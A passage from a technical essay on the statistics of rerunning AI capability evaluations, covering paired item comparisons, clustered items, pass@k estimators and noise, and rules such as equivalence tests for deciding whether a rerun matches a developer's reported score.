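A regulator who wants to know how well a model hacks in general needs to allow for both the choice of items and prediction noise, the variation in the model's answers to the same items. An outsider who repeats the developer's 20 items to check the developer's figure needs to allow only for prediction noise. Ye (2026) points out in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* that a repeat uses the same problems, so differences in their difficulty are not sampling noise.

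The size of the remaining noise follows in a few steps. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that the model solves item *i* on one trial. If the model and set-up are the same in both runs, so is *pᵢ*. A single result is 1 with probability *pᵢ* and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). The variances of independent results add up, so the rerun's result minus the original's has a variance of 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), and on average it is zero. The difference between the two scores is the sum of these item differences divided by *n*. Dividing by *n* divides the variance by *n*², so

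variance of the difference = (2/*n*) × the mean of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) over the items

The term *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 for an item the model solves half the time and zero for an item it always or never solves.

A model can average 50% on two 20-item tests but vary more between runs on one than on the other. On the first test, the model has an even chance of solving each item. The variance of the difference between two properly conducted runs is 2/20 × 0.25 = 0.025, so the standard deviation is 15.8 points, and 95% of differences fall within about 31 points. On the second, the model always solves 8 items, never solves another 8, and has an even chance on the remaining 4. The mean of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of solving an item, is 0.05 instead of 0.25, so 95% of differences fall within about 14 points.

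Both ranges are based on the bell curve, which is continuous, but real scores move in steps of 5 points. Exact counting shows that 96% of pairs of runs on the first test differ by six items or fewer. On the second test, 93% differ by two items or fewer, and 99% by three or fewer.

On the second test, the score is always between 8 and 12, so a rerun of 8 after an original of 12 means that the model solved all four uncertain items the first time and none the second. Two properly conducted runs differ by that much, in either direction, in only 2 of 256 cases, or 0.8%. Fisher's test, however, gives the same two scores a p-value of 0.34, so an outsider who relied on it would miss a discrepancy worth investigating.

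The usual error bar is too wide here because it includes the spread in difficulty across items. It uses *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the average success rate. This equals the mean of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) plus the variance of *pᵢ* across items, where *pᵢ* is the success rate on item *i* and the variance is the spread in difficulty. In Ye's extreme case, the model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. The score is then exactly 50% every time, so any change in it would be real, but the usual formula still gives an error bar.

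According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of AI 800-3, a set of models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which asks questions about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the penguin questions, the models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question, and more of the variation came from differences between questions. A rerun of the penguin task should therefore stay closer to its original score than a rerun of "Formal Fallacies", even though the two averages are about equal.

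Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models to separate the two kinds of variation. Such a model gives each AI system an ability and each question a difficulty, converts the two into a probability of success, and treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. They fitted these models to results from 22 AI systems on three benchmarks. The intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower than those from simple averaging. They also showed that some pairs of systems differ reliably on the fixed benchmark even though the data can't establish a difference on questions of that type in general.

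The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the items, which we can only partly check against the data. A single model's results on 20 items provide little to check them against, so the approach is less attractive there. It is more useful when the developer and the outsider can pool item results from several older models, because those results show which items are hard.

### Comparing item by item

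Nobody knows the *pᵢ* in advance, but even two single-trial runs give some information about them if both sides share their results for each item. An item counts as changed if the model solved it in one run and failed it in the other. The probability of a change is 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), the same quantity as in the variance formula, so the number of changed items estimates the noise. If the model and set-up are the same in both runs, each change is as likely to be a gain as a loss. McNemar's test assumes this and calculates how often fair coin tosses would split the changes at least as unevenly as observed.

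The table starts from an original score of 12 out of 20 and compares Fisher's test with the "mid-p" version of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and is therefore less conservative than the exact version.

| Rerun | Items lost | Items gained | Fisher's p-value | McNemar's mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/20 | 4 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| 8/20 | 8 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
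| 5/20 | 7 | 0 | 0.054 | 0.008 |
| 5/20 | 10 | 3 | 0.054 | 0.057 |

Fisher's test can't distinguish the first row from the second. Four losses and no gains are suspicious, whereas eight losses and four gains suggest that the model is erratic on most of the test. In the third row, pairing turns a borderline result into a clear one.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argued for pairing in AI evaluations, mainly to compare two different models. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so subtracting their scores question by question removes some of the variation in difficulty. In one of Miller's examples, a correlation of 0.5 between two models' question scores cuts the variance of the difference by a third. An honest rerun uses the same model, so the underlying difficulties are identical and all of that variation drops out, leaving the 2/*n* formula above.

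Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version of the paired comparison. Arawjo's simulations support using the mid-p test with the Bonett-Price interval instead. The interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method and is much faster to compute. The tester adds one to the losses, one to the gains and two to the number of items, then applies the ordinary formula for a paired difference. With 20 items, four losses and no gains give an interval from a gain of about 2 percentage points to a loss of about 39, while eight losses and four gains give an interval from a gain of 14 points to a loss of 51. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items.

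All of this requires the results for each item. For a 20-item test, they fit on one line of a spreadsheet, so an outsider should ask for them before paying for more trials.

### Items that come in families

Test items often share a source. Several questions may be about the same passage, or several hacking tasks may use the same vulnerable server. A model that succeeds on one item in such a group will probably succeed on the others, so 20 items from five groups provide less information than 20 unrelated items.

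Miller's remedy is clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as partial repeats of each other. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard errors on Anthropic models' scores were about three times as large as the ordinary ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, they were 10% larger.

Survey statisticians account for related items with a formula called the design effect. If each family has *m* items and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Suppose 20 hacking tasks use five servers, with four tasks per server, and ρ is 0.5. The factor is 2.5, so the 20 tasks provide about as much information as eight unrelated ones.

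Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how drawing problems from fewer sources affects the spread of scores on GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test that generates many variants of each problem from a template. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when Qiu drew ten variants from each of ten templates. Coding tasks from the same software project had much less in common than variants of the same template, but 40 SWE-bench tasks from two projects gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks chosen at random.

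Clustered methods become unreliable when there are few families. Resampling whole templates gave 85% coverage with ten templates, and resampling whole projects gave 0% when all 40 tasks came from one project, because there were no other projects to draw. To address this, Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results on the same benchmark. Data from ten earlier SWE-bench entries predicted the spread for a typical new entry to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two projects.

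All this matters when generalizing from these items to others, as when an outsider writes new items because the developer keeps the originals secret, or has time to run only some of the originals. In a rerun on identical items, families don't distort the comparison as long as the trials are independent, since each item is equally difficult both times. The exception is a fault that affects a whole family in one run. If a server shared by four tasks crashes, all four fail together, and McNemar's test counts one accident as four separate losses.

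### What more trials can fix

Repeated trials on each item reduce the prediction noise and show how much of it there is. With a single trial per item, a score of 10 out of 20 looks the same whether every item is a coin flip or none is, but five trials per item make it obvious which is the case.

To estimate the noise from *K* trials, the outsider multiplies each item's share of successes by its share of failures and by *K*/(*K* − 1), then averages over the items. This gives an estimate of the mean of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) to use in the formula. With only a few runs, this method is much more precise than estimating the noise from the spread of overall scores between runs. In Wang's example, with five runs of 100 coin-flip items, the variance of the whole-run estimate is about 500 times that of the item-by-item estimate. The item-by-item method assumes that chance affects each item independently.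 If the overall scores vary much more than it predicts, something that affects many items at once, such as a slow server, has probably changed between runs.

If the developer ran *K* trials per item and the outsider runs *M*, the 2 in the variance formula becomes 1/*K* + 1/*M*. For the two 20-item tests described earlier, 95% of differences then fall within these margins:

| Developer's trials per item | Outsider's trials per item | All 20 items are coin flips | Only 4 items are coin flips |
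|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 31 points | 14 points |
| 1 | 10 | 23 points | 10 points |
| 10 | 10 | 10 points | 4 points |

As on the 500-item test, the developer's single trial limits the second row.

How the outsider spreads the trials over the items also affects the comparison. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) presents methods that use disagreements between trials of the same task to build intervals with guaranteed coverage for the full benchmark score. On results from LiveCodeBench, a coding test, its preferred full-coverage design and a uniform baseline both used 1,100 outputs per model configuration. The full-coverage design gave narrower intervals for 15 of 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

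Running more trials per item helps much less in estimating how the model would do on other items than on the same ones. Miller considers a case where the items' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Four trials per item halve the variance of the score, but no number of trials can remove more than two-thirds of it. With 20 items, extra trials could shrink the usual margin of 22 points to about 13. Reducing it further would take more items, or more varied ones.

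Pooling repeated trials as if each were a new item is also a mistake. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) analyses 14 AI systems that each attempted 99 coding problems five times. Treating each system's 495 results as independent gave an interval about twice as wide as it should be for those 99 problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones. A developer who publishes such an interval without explaining it leaves outsiders with a figure that is wrong for both the original problems and new ones.

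Adding items can't make up for a difference in scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 attempts on 22 agent benchmarks and measured how reliably the benchmarks rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold scored at least 0.935. Rankings of models alone, meant to hold regardless of scaffold, scored between 0.148 and 0.841. Most benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds, so adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised these figures by less than 0.1.

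Statistics are least helpful when successes are rare. Suppose the developer's run solved 1 of 20 hard hacking tasks and the rerun solved none. No test would find a difference between those scores. But if the success was genuine, it proves that the model can do the task, because a flag can't be captured by guessing. Wang makes the same point with an unsolved mathematical problem, where one solution would satisfy everyone. If the model succeeds on the hacking task 30% of the time, a rerun with one trial has a 70% chance of missing that ability, while a rerun with ten trials has only a 3% chance. The outsider should therefore run extra trials of that task and read the transcript of the original success to check that it was genuine.

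## Comparing results reported as pass@k

Developers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, when they want to know whether a model can do something at all. Pass@k is hard to compare between two runs because it enlarges some differences in single-trial success rates and shrinks others, and testers calculate it in different ways.

### Estimating pass@k

If the model solves an item with probability *p* on each trial, all *k* trials fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the item's pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The score for the whole test is the average over its items.

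The obvious way to measure this is to run *k* trials per item and see whether any succeeded, but the result is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, ran more trials than they needed, 200 per programming problem for values of *k* up to 100. If *c* of an item's *n* trials succeed, their estimate is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*. Since *n* − *c* trials failed, C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of the possible groups of *k* contain nothing but failures. The formula therefore gives the share of groups with at least one success.

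The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. Any group of *k* independent trials contains a success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the average over all the groups has that expected value. The overlap between groups affects only the spread of the estimate.

Putting the observed success rate, *c*/*n*, into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* tends to underestimate pass@k. It amounts to drawing the *k* trials with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn twice and all-failure groups become too common. With one success in 20 trials and *k* = 10, half of all groups of 10 different trials contain the success, so the unbiased estimate is 0.50, but this formula gives 0.40.

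The shortcut's error also depends on the number of trials. For an item with a true success rate of 10%, pass@10 is 65%. The shortcut gives 64% on average with 200 trials, but only 57% with 20. An outsider who ran fewer trials than the developer would get a lower score even if nothing else had changed. Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut still underestimates pass@k somewhat even when *n* is more than five times *k*.

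### Differences that grow and shrink

With *k* = 10, single-trial success rates of 5% and 10% become 40% and 65%, so a 5-point difference grows to 25 points. Rates of 30% and 50% become 97% and 99.9%, so a 20-point difference shrinks to about 3 points. Small differences grow when single-trial rates are below about 23% and shrink when they are above it.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) uses about 500 business tasks in five areas to compare a Qwen model before and after extra reinforcement learning. The extra training raised pass@1 in every area, by 4 to 14.5 points. At pass@5 the 95% interval for the overall difference included zero, and at pass@20 the two versions scored almost the same. The intervals are wider than a rerun on identical items needs, because they also allow for the choice of tasks. If a developer had tested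 one version and an outsider the other, their pass@20 scores would have looked like a match.

The average pass@1 can't be converted into pass@k, because pass@k depends on how the successes are spread over the items. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 20 items, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@10 is 65%. If it always solves two items and never solves the other 18, both scores are 10%.

### Noise

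With 20 trials and *k* = 10, an item scores 0 with no successes, 0.50 with one, 0.76 with two and 0.89 with three. A single lucky success on a hard item therefore earns half the item's full marks, compared with a twentieth under pass@1.

Milletarì and Kundu and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the paper that introduced the business tasks, give an exact formula for this noise. Writing *h*(*c*) for the score that *c* successes earn, the variance of one item's estimate is

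Σ *h*(*c*)² × C(*n*, *c*) *p*^*c* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *c*) − [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*]²

with the sum running over every *c* from 0 to *n*. In a rerun on identical items, the variance of the whole score is the average of the item variances divided by the number of items.

The table applies the formula to two versions of a 20-item test, with 20 trials per item in each run. To keep the example simple, every item in a run has the same success rate.

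| Success rates in the two runs | Gap in pass@1 | Standard deviation of that gap | Gap in pass@10 | Standard deviation of that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 5 points | 1.9 | 25 points | 9.8 |
| 30% and 50% | 20 points | 3.4 | 2.7 points | 1.5 |

On the hard items in the first row, pass@10 makes the gap five times as large but no easier to detect, because the noise grows by about the same factor. On the easier items in the second row, it shrinks the gap from almost six standard deviations to less than two, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

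Noise is worst when *n* equals *k*, because each item can then score only 0 or 1. Running 10 trials per item instead of 20 would raise the 9.8 in the table to 15.3. Suppose a tester runs a task 16 times and passes the model if any trial succeeds. A model that succeeds on 5% of trials will pass 56% of the time, so two such sets of 16 trials will disagree about that task almost half the time, even if both are done honestly.

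The formula needs the true *p*, which is unknown. Using *c*/*n* instead makes the estimated noise on an item zero when every trial failed, a false certainty common in small tests. One remedy is to use (*c* + ½)/(*n* + 1), which appears in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026). For 0 successes in 20 trials, this gives the item's pass@10 a standard deviation of 28 points instead of zero.

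### What has to agree

Before comparing two pass@k figures, an outsider needs to know *k*, the number of trials, the estimator, whether the trials were independent, and who or what picked the best attempt. One document can contain several conventions. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reports three cybersecurity tests in three ways:

| Test | Trials per item | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
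| Professional capture-the-flag tasks | 16 | pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on real web applications | 3 | pass@1 |
| Cyber range, 13 attacks on simulated networks | 16 | Pass if at least one trial succeeds |

A rollout is a trial, but "the best set" is ambiguous. If it means the best 12 of the 16 trials, a task with a single success scores 1, and the figure is a pass@16. Chen and colleagues' formula for pass@12 would give that task 0.75. The phrase might also mean the best of several configurations. An outsider can't reproduce the number without asking which meaning was intended.

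In the cyber range, *n* and *k* are both 16, so a published pass could mean anywhere from one success to 16. GPT-5.5 Instant failed a scenario about setting up a hidden communication channel but passed an expanded version of it. The model may have been unlucky in all 16 attempts at the original or lucky once on the expanded version, or there may be a real difference between the two.

If both sides use the unbiased estimator, they can run different numbers of trials and still estimate the same quantity, provided *n* is at least *k* on each side. The side with fewer trials has a noisier estimate. If either side used the shortcut, a difference in *n* also shifts the score.

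Independence fails when one attempt can affect another, for instance if the agent keeps its notes or works on a machine that still holds files from the last attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more basic mistake in coding evaluations, which is counting the unit tests run on one program as separate attempts. A program that passes 4 of its 10 unit tests then gets a "pass@5" of 0.98, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.00, although both programs are broken. In a simulation with three invented agents, this mistake raised scores by 0.85 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1.

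How the best attempt is selected matters nearly as much. Pass@k assumes a grader that can check every attempt against the right answer. Chen and colleagues generated 100 programs for each of 164 problems with a model called Codex-S. For 77.5% of the problems, at least one program passed the unit tests. When they submitted only the program with the highest average probability per token under the model, the success rate was 44.5%, not far above the 37.7% for a single attempt. If a developer uses the model to select the final answer and an outsider uses the grader, they are running different tests, even if both allow 100 attempts.

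Sampling settings also need to suit *k*. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which raises the chance that at least one is correct. An outsider who copies the temperature from the developer's pass@1 test may understate pass@100.

### Going back to the counts

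Most of these problems disappear if both sides share the number of successes and trials for each item. The outsider can then compare pass@1 and the item results directly, using the methods for small tests, and calculate pass@k for any *k* up to the smaller number of trials. If the developer ran 20 trials per item and the outsider ran only eight, they can still compare pass@8.

*Don't Pass@k (2025)* recommends replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the success rate and an interval around it, because pass@k ranks models unreliably when there are few trials. If all success rates are assumed equally likely beforehand, the estimate ranks models in the same order as pass@1.

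When the developer has published a pass@k score for each item, along with *n* and *k*, the outsider can often solve the formula for the number of successes. With 20 trials and *k* = 10, a score of 0.500 means one success and 0.763 means two. If scores are given to three decimals, this works for up to seven successes, but from eight on every score rounds to 1.000. If *n* equals *k*, the outsider can tell only whether any trial succeeded.

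A large change in an item's pass@k often reflects a small change in its number of successes. For example, a drop in pass@10 from 0.76 to 0.50 may mean one success in 20 samples instead of two.

Comparing many items one at a time will also turn up some differences by chance. Milletarì and Kundu calculated a 95% interval for the change on each of 104 banking tasks, and 46 of the intervals excluded zero. Chance alone would produce about five, so the two versions clearly differ. On a 40-item test, two such intervals would be unremarkable. Their method also uses *c*/*n* to estimate the noise, which produces too many false differences when one of the counts is zero. It would flag a change from 0 to 4 successes out of 20, while Fisher's exact test gives that change a p-value of 0.11.

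### When the developer published only the final figure

Without the counts, the outsider can still estimate the same quantity by using the developer's *k*, running at least *k* trials per item and applying the unbiased formula. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck (2026)* recommends two to four times *k* trials per item.

The same paper shows how to bound the noise in a published figure without any item results. The tester finds the success rate at which the variance of one item's estimate is greatest, assumes that every item has that rate, and divides by the number of items. For pass@10 on a 40-item test, the worst-case 95% margins are:

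| Trials per item | Margin for one score |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±15.5 points |
| 20 | ±10.1 points |
| 40 | ±6.9 points |

If the developer doesn't state the number of trials, the cautious assumption is that *n* equals *k*. With 10 trials by the developer and 40 by the outsider, the margin for the difference between the two scores is √(15.5² + 6.9²), or about 17 points. The true margin is probably smaller, since real tests also contain items that the model almost always or almost never solves, so a gap of more than 17 points would be hard to explain by chance in the trials.

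If the two sides used different values of *k*, one side's result gives only a range for the other's. Singh and Singh show that if a share *R* of items fail all of *n* trials on average, the share that fail all of a larger number *k* lies between *R*^(*k*/*n*) and *R*. The lower limit applies when all items are equally hard, and the upper limit when the model always solves some items and never solves the rest. Suppose the outsider's pass@5 is 40%, so *R* is 0.6. Pass@10 must then be between 40% and 64%. Ignoring sampling noise, a developer's pass@10 of 55% is compatible with the outsider's result, but 70% is not. Converting to pass@1 usually gives a range too wide to be useful. For example, a pass@10 of 65% is compatible with any pass@1 from 10% to 65%.

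Having the full counts narrows the range, but not always by much. Singh and Singh took public data in which Llama-3-70B had tried 128 mathematics problems 10,000 times each, and worked out what could be inferred about pass@1000 from only 16 trials per problem. The share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 trials could have been anything from 0.003% to 7.6%, while the figure from the full data was 3.1%. More problems of the same kind wouldn't have narrowed the range, because it depends on success rates too low to show up in 16 trials. Fitting a curve to the counts can give a better forecast, but only if the assumed curve is right.

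### Whether pass@k suits dangerous capabilities

The main argument for pass@k is that attackers can retry. A 5% success rate per attempt gives someone with ten attempts a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Seah and colleagues suggest that pass@10 may be the better measure where a task needs only one success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the same reasoning to defence. In its test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, the model must avoid giving unsafe help in every one of *n* attacks. If a model has a 99% chance of resisting each independent attack, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attacks.

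But retrying helps only if the attacker can tell which attempt worked. A flag or a working exploit makes that obvious. In biology, someone who asks a model ten times why a laboratory procedure failed may get ten different answers, with no grader to identify the right one. An expert might recognize it, but a novice would have to test the answers in the laboratory, which takes time and materials. For a novice, pass@10 on such questions overstates how much the model helps, much as Codex-S did far worse when it had to choose among its own programs.

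Failed attempts can also have consequences. OpenAI reports pass@1 on CVE-Bench because consistency affects both the cost of finding vulnerabilities and the chance of evading systems that look for repeated attacks. One of OpenAI's cyber range scenarios temporarily locks the model out if it sets off too many defences.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success per attempt and an attacker plans up to ten attempts, but detection after any failure ends the attack. With no risk of detection, the overall chance of success is 40%. It drops to 27% if each failure has a 10% chance of being detected, and to just under 10% if that chance is 50%. Pass@10 is therefore a fair measure of the danger from an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the target, but not from one who has to attack a monitored network.

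The outsider can decide whether the two runs match by comparing their success counts, and choose *k* afterwards. They can then calculate pass@k from both sets of counts, setting *k* to the number of attempts a realistic attacker could make and check. If the developer's threshold is itself a pass@k figure, both sides need enough trials to estimate pass@k directly at that value of *k*.

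## Choosing the rule and the tolerance before the rerun

Even with success counts from both sides, someone has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. Testers use several rules for this, and two rules can give opposite answers for the same pair of scores. In the formulas below, *x* is the developer's score, *y* is the outsider's, and *d* = *x* − *y* is the gap. Chance gives each score a standard error, *u*₁ for the developer's and *u*₂ for the outsider's. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the gap is

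*u* = √(*u*₁² + *u*₂²)

### A fixed number of points

Under the simplest rule, the rerun matches if |*d*| ≤ Δ, where Δ is the tolerance in percentage points. Published tolerances for AI evaluations are rare. Neither the European Commission's evaluation rules nor the International Network's guidance contains a figure. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on a draft guide to benchmark testing, says that consistent practices for reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

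The nearest thing to an official figure comes from Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests that the UK institute created with two non-profit groups. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) reports that the maintainers ran leading models on part of each test and checked that the results agreed with the reference implementation "within +/-5% deviation". The maintainers investigated larger gaps, which were fairly common because test authors often leave out details such as the temperature. The 5% could mean 5 percentage points or 5% of the score, which would be 1 point for a score of 20%. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* now asks for "similar performance" and gives no number.

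MLPerf, a set of industry benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware, has a firmer rule. An auditor reruns selected tests on the submitter's own machine and, by convention, treats a 2% difference as material, according to *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022). That threshold is reasonable for a speed averaged over many thousands of samples, which varies little by chance, but it would be unworkable for a test of 20 pass-or-fail items.

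A fixed limit doesn't adjust for noise, so its error rate depends on the test. On a 500-item test where scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, about 2% of faithful reruns will differ from the original by more than 5 points. On a 20-item test where the model has a 50% chance of solving each item and tries each once, 64% will. Testing only part of a benchmark makes the problem worse. Abbas and colleagues' contributors often used 10% to 20% of the items to save money. A fifth of Cybench is eight tasks, each worth 12.5 points, so two runs on those tasks would have to solve exactly the same number to stay within 5 points.

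### Rules that measure the gap against noise

Many people check whether the rerun falls inside the original's 95% confidence interval, expecting an honest rerun to do so 95% of the time. But the interval allows only for noise in the original, and the rerun has noise too. If both runs are the same size, the gap between their results has a standard error of *u*₁ × √2, where *u*₁ is the original's standard error. The interval's half-width of 1.96*u*₁ is then only 1.39 standard errors of the gap. If the gap is normally distributed, the rerun will fall inside the interval about 83% of the time, the long-run figure that Lakens (2016) gives for 95% intervals. If an outsider runs a quarter as many trials as the developer, the rerun will fall inside only 62% of the time.

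On short tests, the same rule can be far too lenient. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) counts how often models reject flawed problems. Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 in the first run and 8 of 18 in a retest. The retest passed because its rate fell inside the first run's Wilson interval of 29% to 71%, but any count from 6 to 12 would have passed. The two runs reached the same verdict on only 11 of the 18 items.

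A test for a difference accounts for the noise in both scores. It computes *d*/*u* and reports a difference if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens about 5% of the time when there is no true difference. Epoch AI used a version of this test to compare eight models' published GPQA-Diamond scores with its own reruns, but it treated its own score as the baseline and counted only its own standard error. Every p-value was above 0.3, and Epoch AI concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores on this benchmark. For Claude Opus 4.1, the scores were 74.9% and 73.2%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. With a standard error that large, the developer could have reported a score 6 points above Epoch AI's without failing the test.

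A prediction interval gives the range in which one more run should fall. If the developer's *n* runs have mean *x* and standard deviation *s*, the interval is

*x* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

where *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, because *s* is itself an estimate. *CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published papers, builds such intervals from three manual reproductions. With three runs, a 95% interval extends 5.0 standard deviations either side of the mean. With ten, it extends 2.4. If *s* is 1.5 points, that is 7.5 points against 3.6.

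A matching rule based on only a few runs is too strict unless it corrects for the small number of runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes reruns of model training and checks whether each result lies within two standard deviations of the mean of three released runs. If the standard deviation comes from those three runs alone, about 23% of honest reruns will fail such a check.

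Another homemade rule becomes more lenient as testers collect more data. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports a difference between two set-ups only if it exceeds the sum of their ranges (each set-up's highest repeated score minus its lowest), with a tiny allowance for rounding. The ranges grow as repeats accumulate, while the noise in the averages shrinks. The difference typically has to exceed 2.3 of its standard errors with two repeats per set-up, and nearly 14 with ten.

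### Scores from laboratory testing

In proficiency testing (PT), a long-established way of checking laboratories, an organiser compares each laboratory's result with an assigned value. *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet from Eurachem, a European network of analytical chemists, explains the usual scores and the limits in the international standard ISO 13528. Here *x* stands in for the assigned value, and σ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable.

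| Score | Formula | Limits for the absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| *z* | (*y* − *x*)/σ | Up to 2 acceptable; between 2 and 3 a warning; 3 or more unacceptable |
| *z′* | (*y* − *x*)/√(σ² + *u*₁²) | Same as for *z* |
| ζ (zeta) | (*y* − *x*)/√(*u*₁² + *u*₂²) | Same as for *z* |
| En | (*y* − *x*)/√(*U*₁² + *U*₂²) | Below 1 acceptable |

The *U*s in the last row are expanded uncertainties, usually twice the standard error, which makes En half of ζ. A gap of 2.6 standard errors is therefore a warning on the ζ scale but a failure on the En scale, so an outsider who uses these scores has to choose one before the rerun.

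The *z* score amounts to a fixed tolerance and works only if the assigned value is precise. Eurachem recommends switching to *z′* once *u*₁ exceeds 0.3σ. One trial on each of 20 items with a 50% chance of success gives a standard error of 11 percentage points, so *z* would be suitable only if σ were at least 37 points.

Both ζ and En adjust for noise, but like the difference test, they let a laboratory with a very imprecise method pass, because the imprecision makes its score small. In proficiency testing, the assigned value can be independent of the participants' results. In a rerun, the developer's score is one of the two results in dispute, so a high En shows that the two disagree but not which is wrong.

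### Detectable effects and risk thresholds

Psychologists have a similar problem when a repeated experiment finds no effect. *Small Telescopes* (Simonsohn, 2015) proposes checking whether the repeat rules out effects large enough for the original study to have detected. The cut-off is the effect size that would have given the original a 33% chance of a significant result. According to Simonsohn's blog, Data Colada, if the true effect is zero, the repeat needs about 2.5 times the original's sample to have an 80% chance of showing that the effect is below the cut-off.

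This method suits claims that one model beats another. Suppose a developer reports that a new model scores 20 points above an older one, with 60 trials of each and success rates near 50%. The standard error of the improvement is 9.1 points, so a true improvement of 14 points (1.52 standard errors) would have had a 33% chance of reaching significance. A larger rerun that puts the improvement clearly below 14 points would undermine the claim.

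The method suits an ordinary rerun poorly, because a single score has no natural zero effect to test against. The cut-off also depends on how much testing the developer did, so a developer who tests less is harder to contradict. With 15 trials of each model instead of 60, the cut-off doubles to 28 points.

Requiring only that both runs fall on the same side of a risk threshold is also a poor rule. As in the ten-item example at the start, it can pass results that differ widely and fail results that barely differ. If the model's true success rate is exactly at the threshold, two properly conducted runs will land on opposite sides about half the time.

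### Three verdicts

Under all the rules so far, the outsider reports a match unless they find a discrepancy. Running fewer trials therefore makes them more likely to report a match.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the match. The usual version combines two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap above Δ and the other to rule out a gap below −Δ. Each has a 5% error rate, which amounts to requiring the 90% confidence interval for the gap to lie wholly within the tolerance:

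−Δ < *d* − 1.645*u* and *d* + 1.645*u* < Δ

Applied to Epoch AI's figures and standard errors, this test gives a more informative result than eight large p-values. All eight models match within a tolerance of 10 points, but only GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen 3 match within 5.

Equivalence tests are still uncommon in AI. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model (one stored at lower precision to save memory) performs as well as the original. None came with a tolerance stated in advance or with results for each item on the relevant tasks. Singh noted that the claims might be true, but readers had no way to check them.

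An equivalence test alone can't tell a real gap from a shortage of data, since either can make it fail. Combining it with a test for a difference gives three verdicts:

| 90% interval within the tolerance? | 95% interval excludes zero? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Match |
| No | Yes | Discrepancy |
| No | No | Inconclusive |

A real difference between two results can still count as a match if it is within the tolerance. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, used a 10-point tolerance to check whether models do equally well in both languages. All 12 models in the analysis passed. On the three tasks with matched items, four of the models showed statistically significant differences, none larger than 4.8 points. With enough trials, almost any two pipelines will show a detectable difference, and the tolerance keeps trivial differences from becoming disputes.

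A discrepancy verdict only starts an investigation, so good evidence of a real gap that may exceed the tolerance is enough to justify one. Some people would require the whole interval to lie outside the tolerance, which would be right if the verdict led directly to a penalty. An inconclusive verdict calls for more trials and shouldn't count against the developer.

### Verdicts on two pairs from Singapore and Korea

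Baek and colleagues ran the same scenarios through two separately built pipelines but set no tolerance. They concluded from the scores that results are hard to reproduce with independent pipelines. A tolerance of 10 points allows a more specific verdict on each pair of scores. The table uses two pairs from Singapore's scenarios, treats Singapore's pipeline as the original, and assumes that all 60 runs on each side are independent.

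| Rule | Model B: 35/60 and 21/60 | Model A: 10/60 and 9/60 |
|---|---|---|
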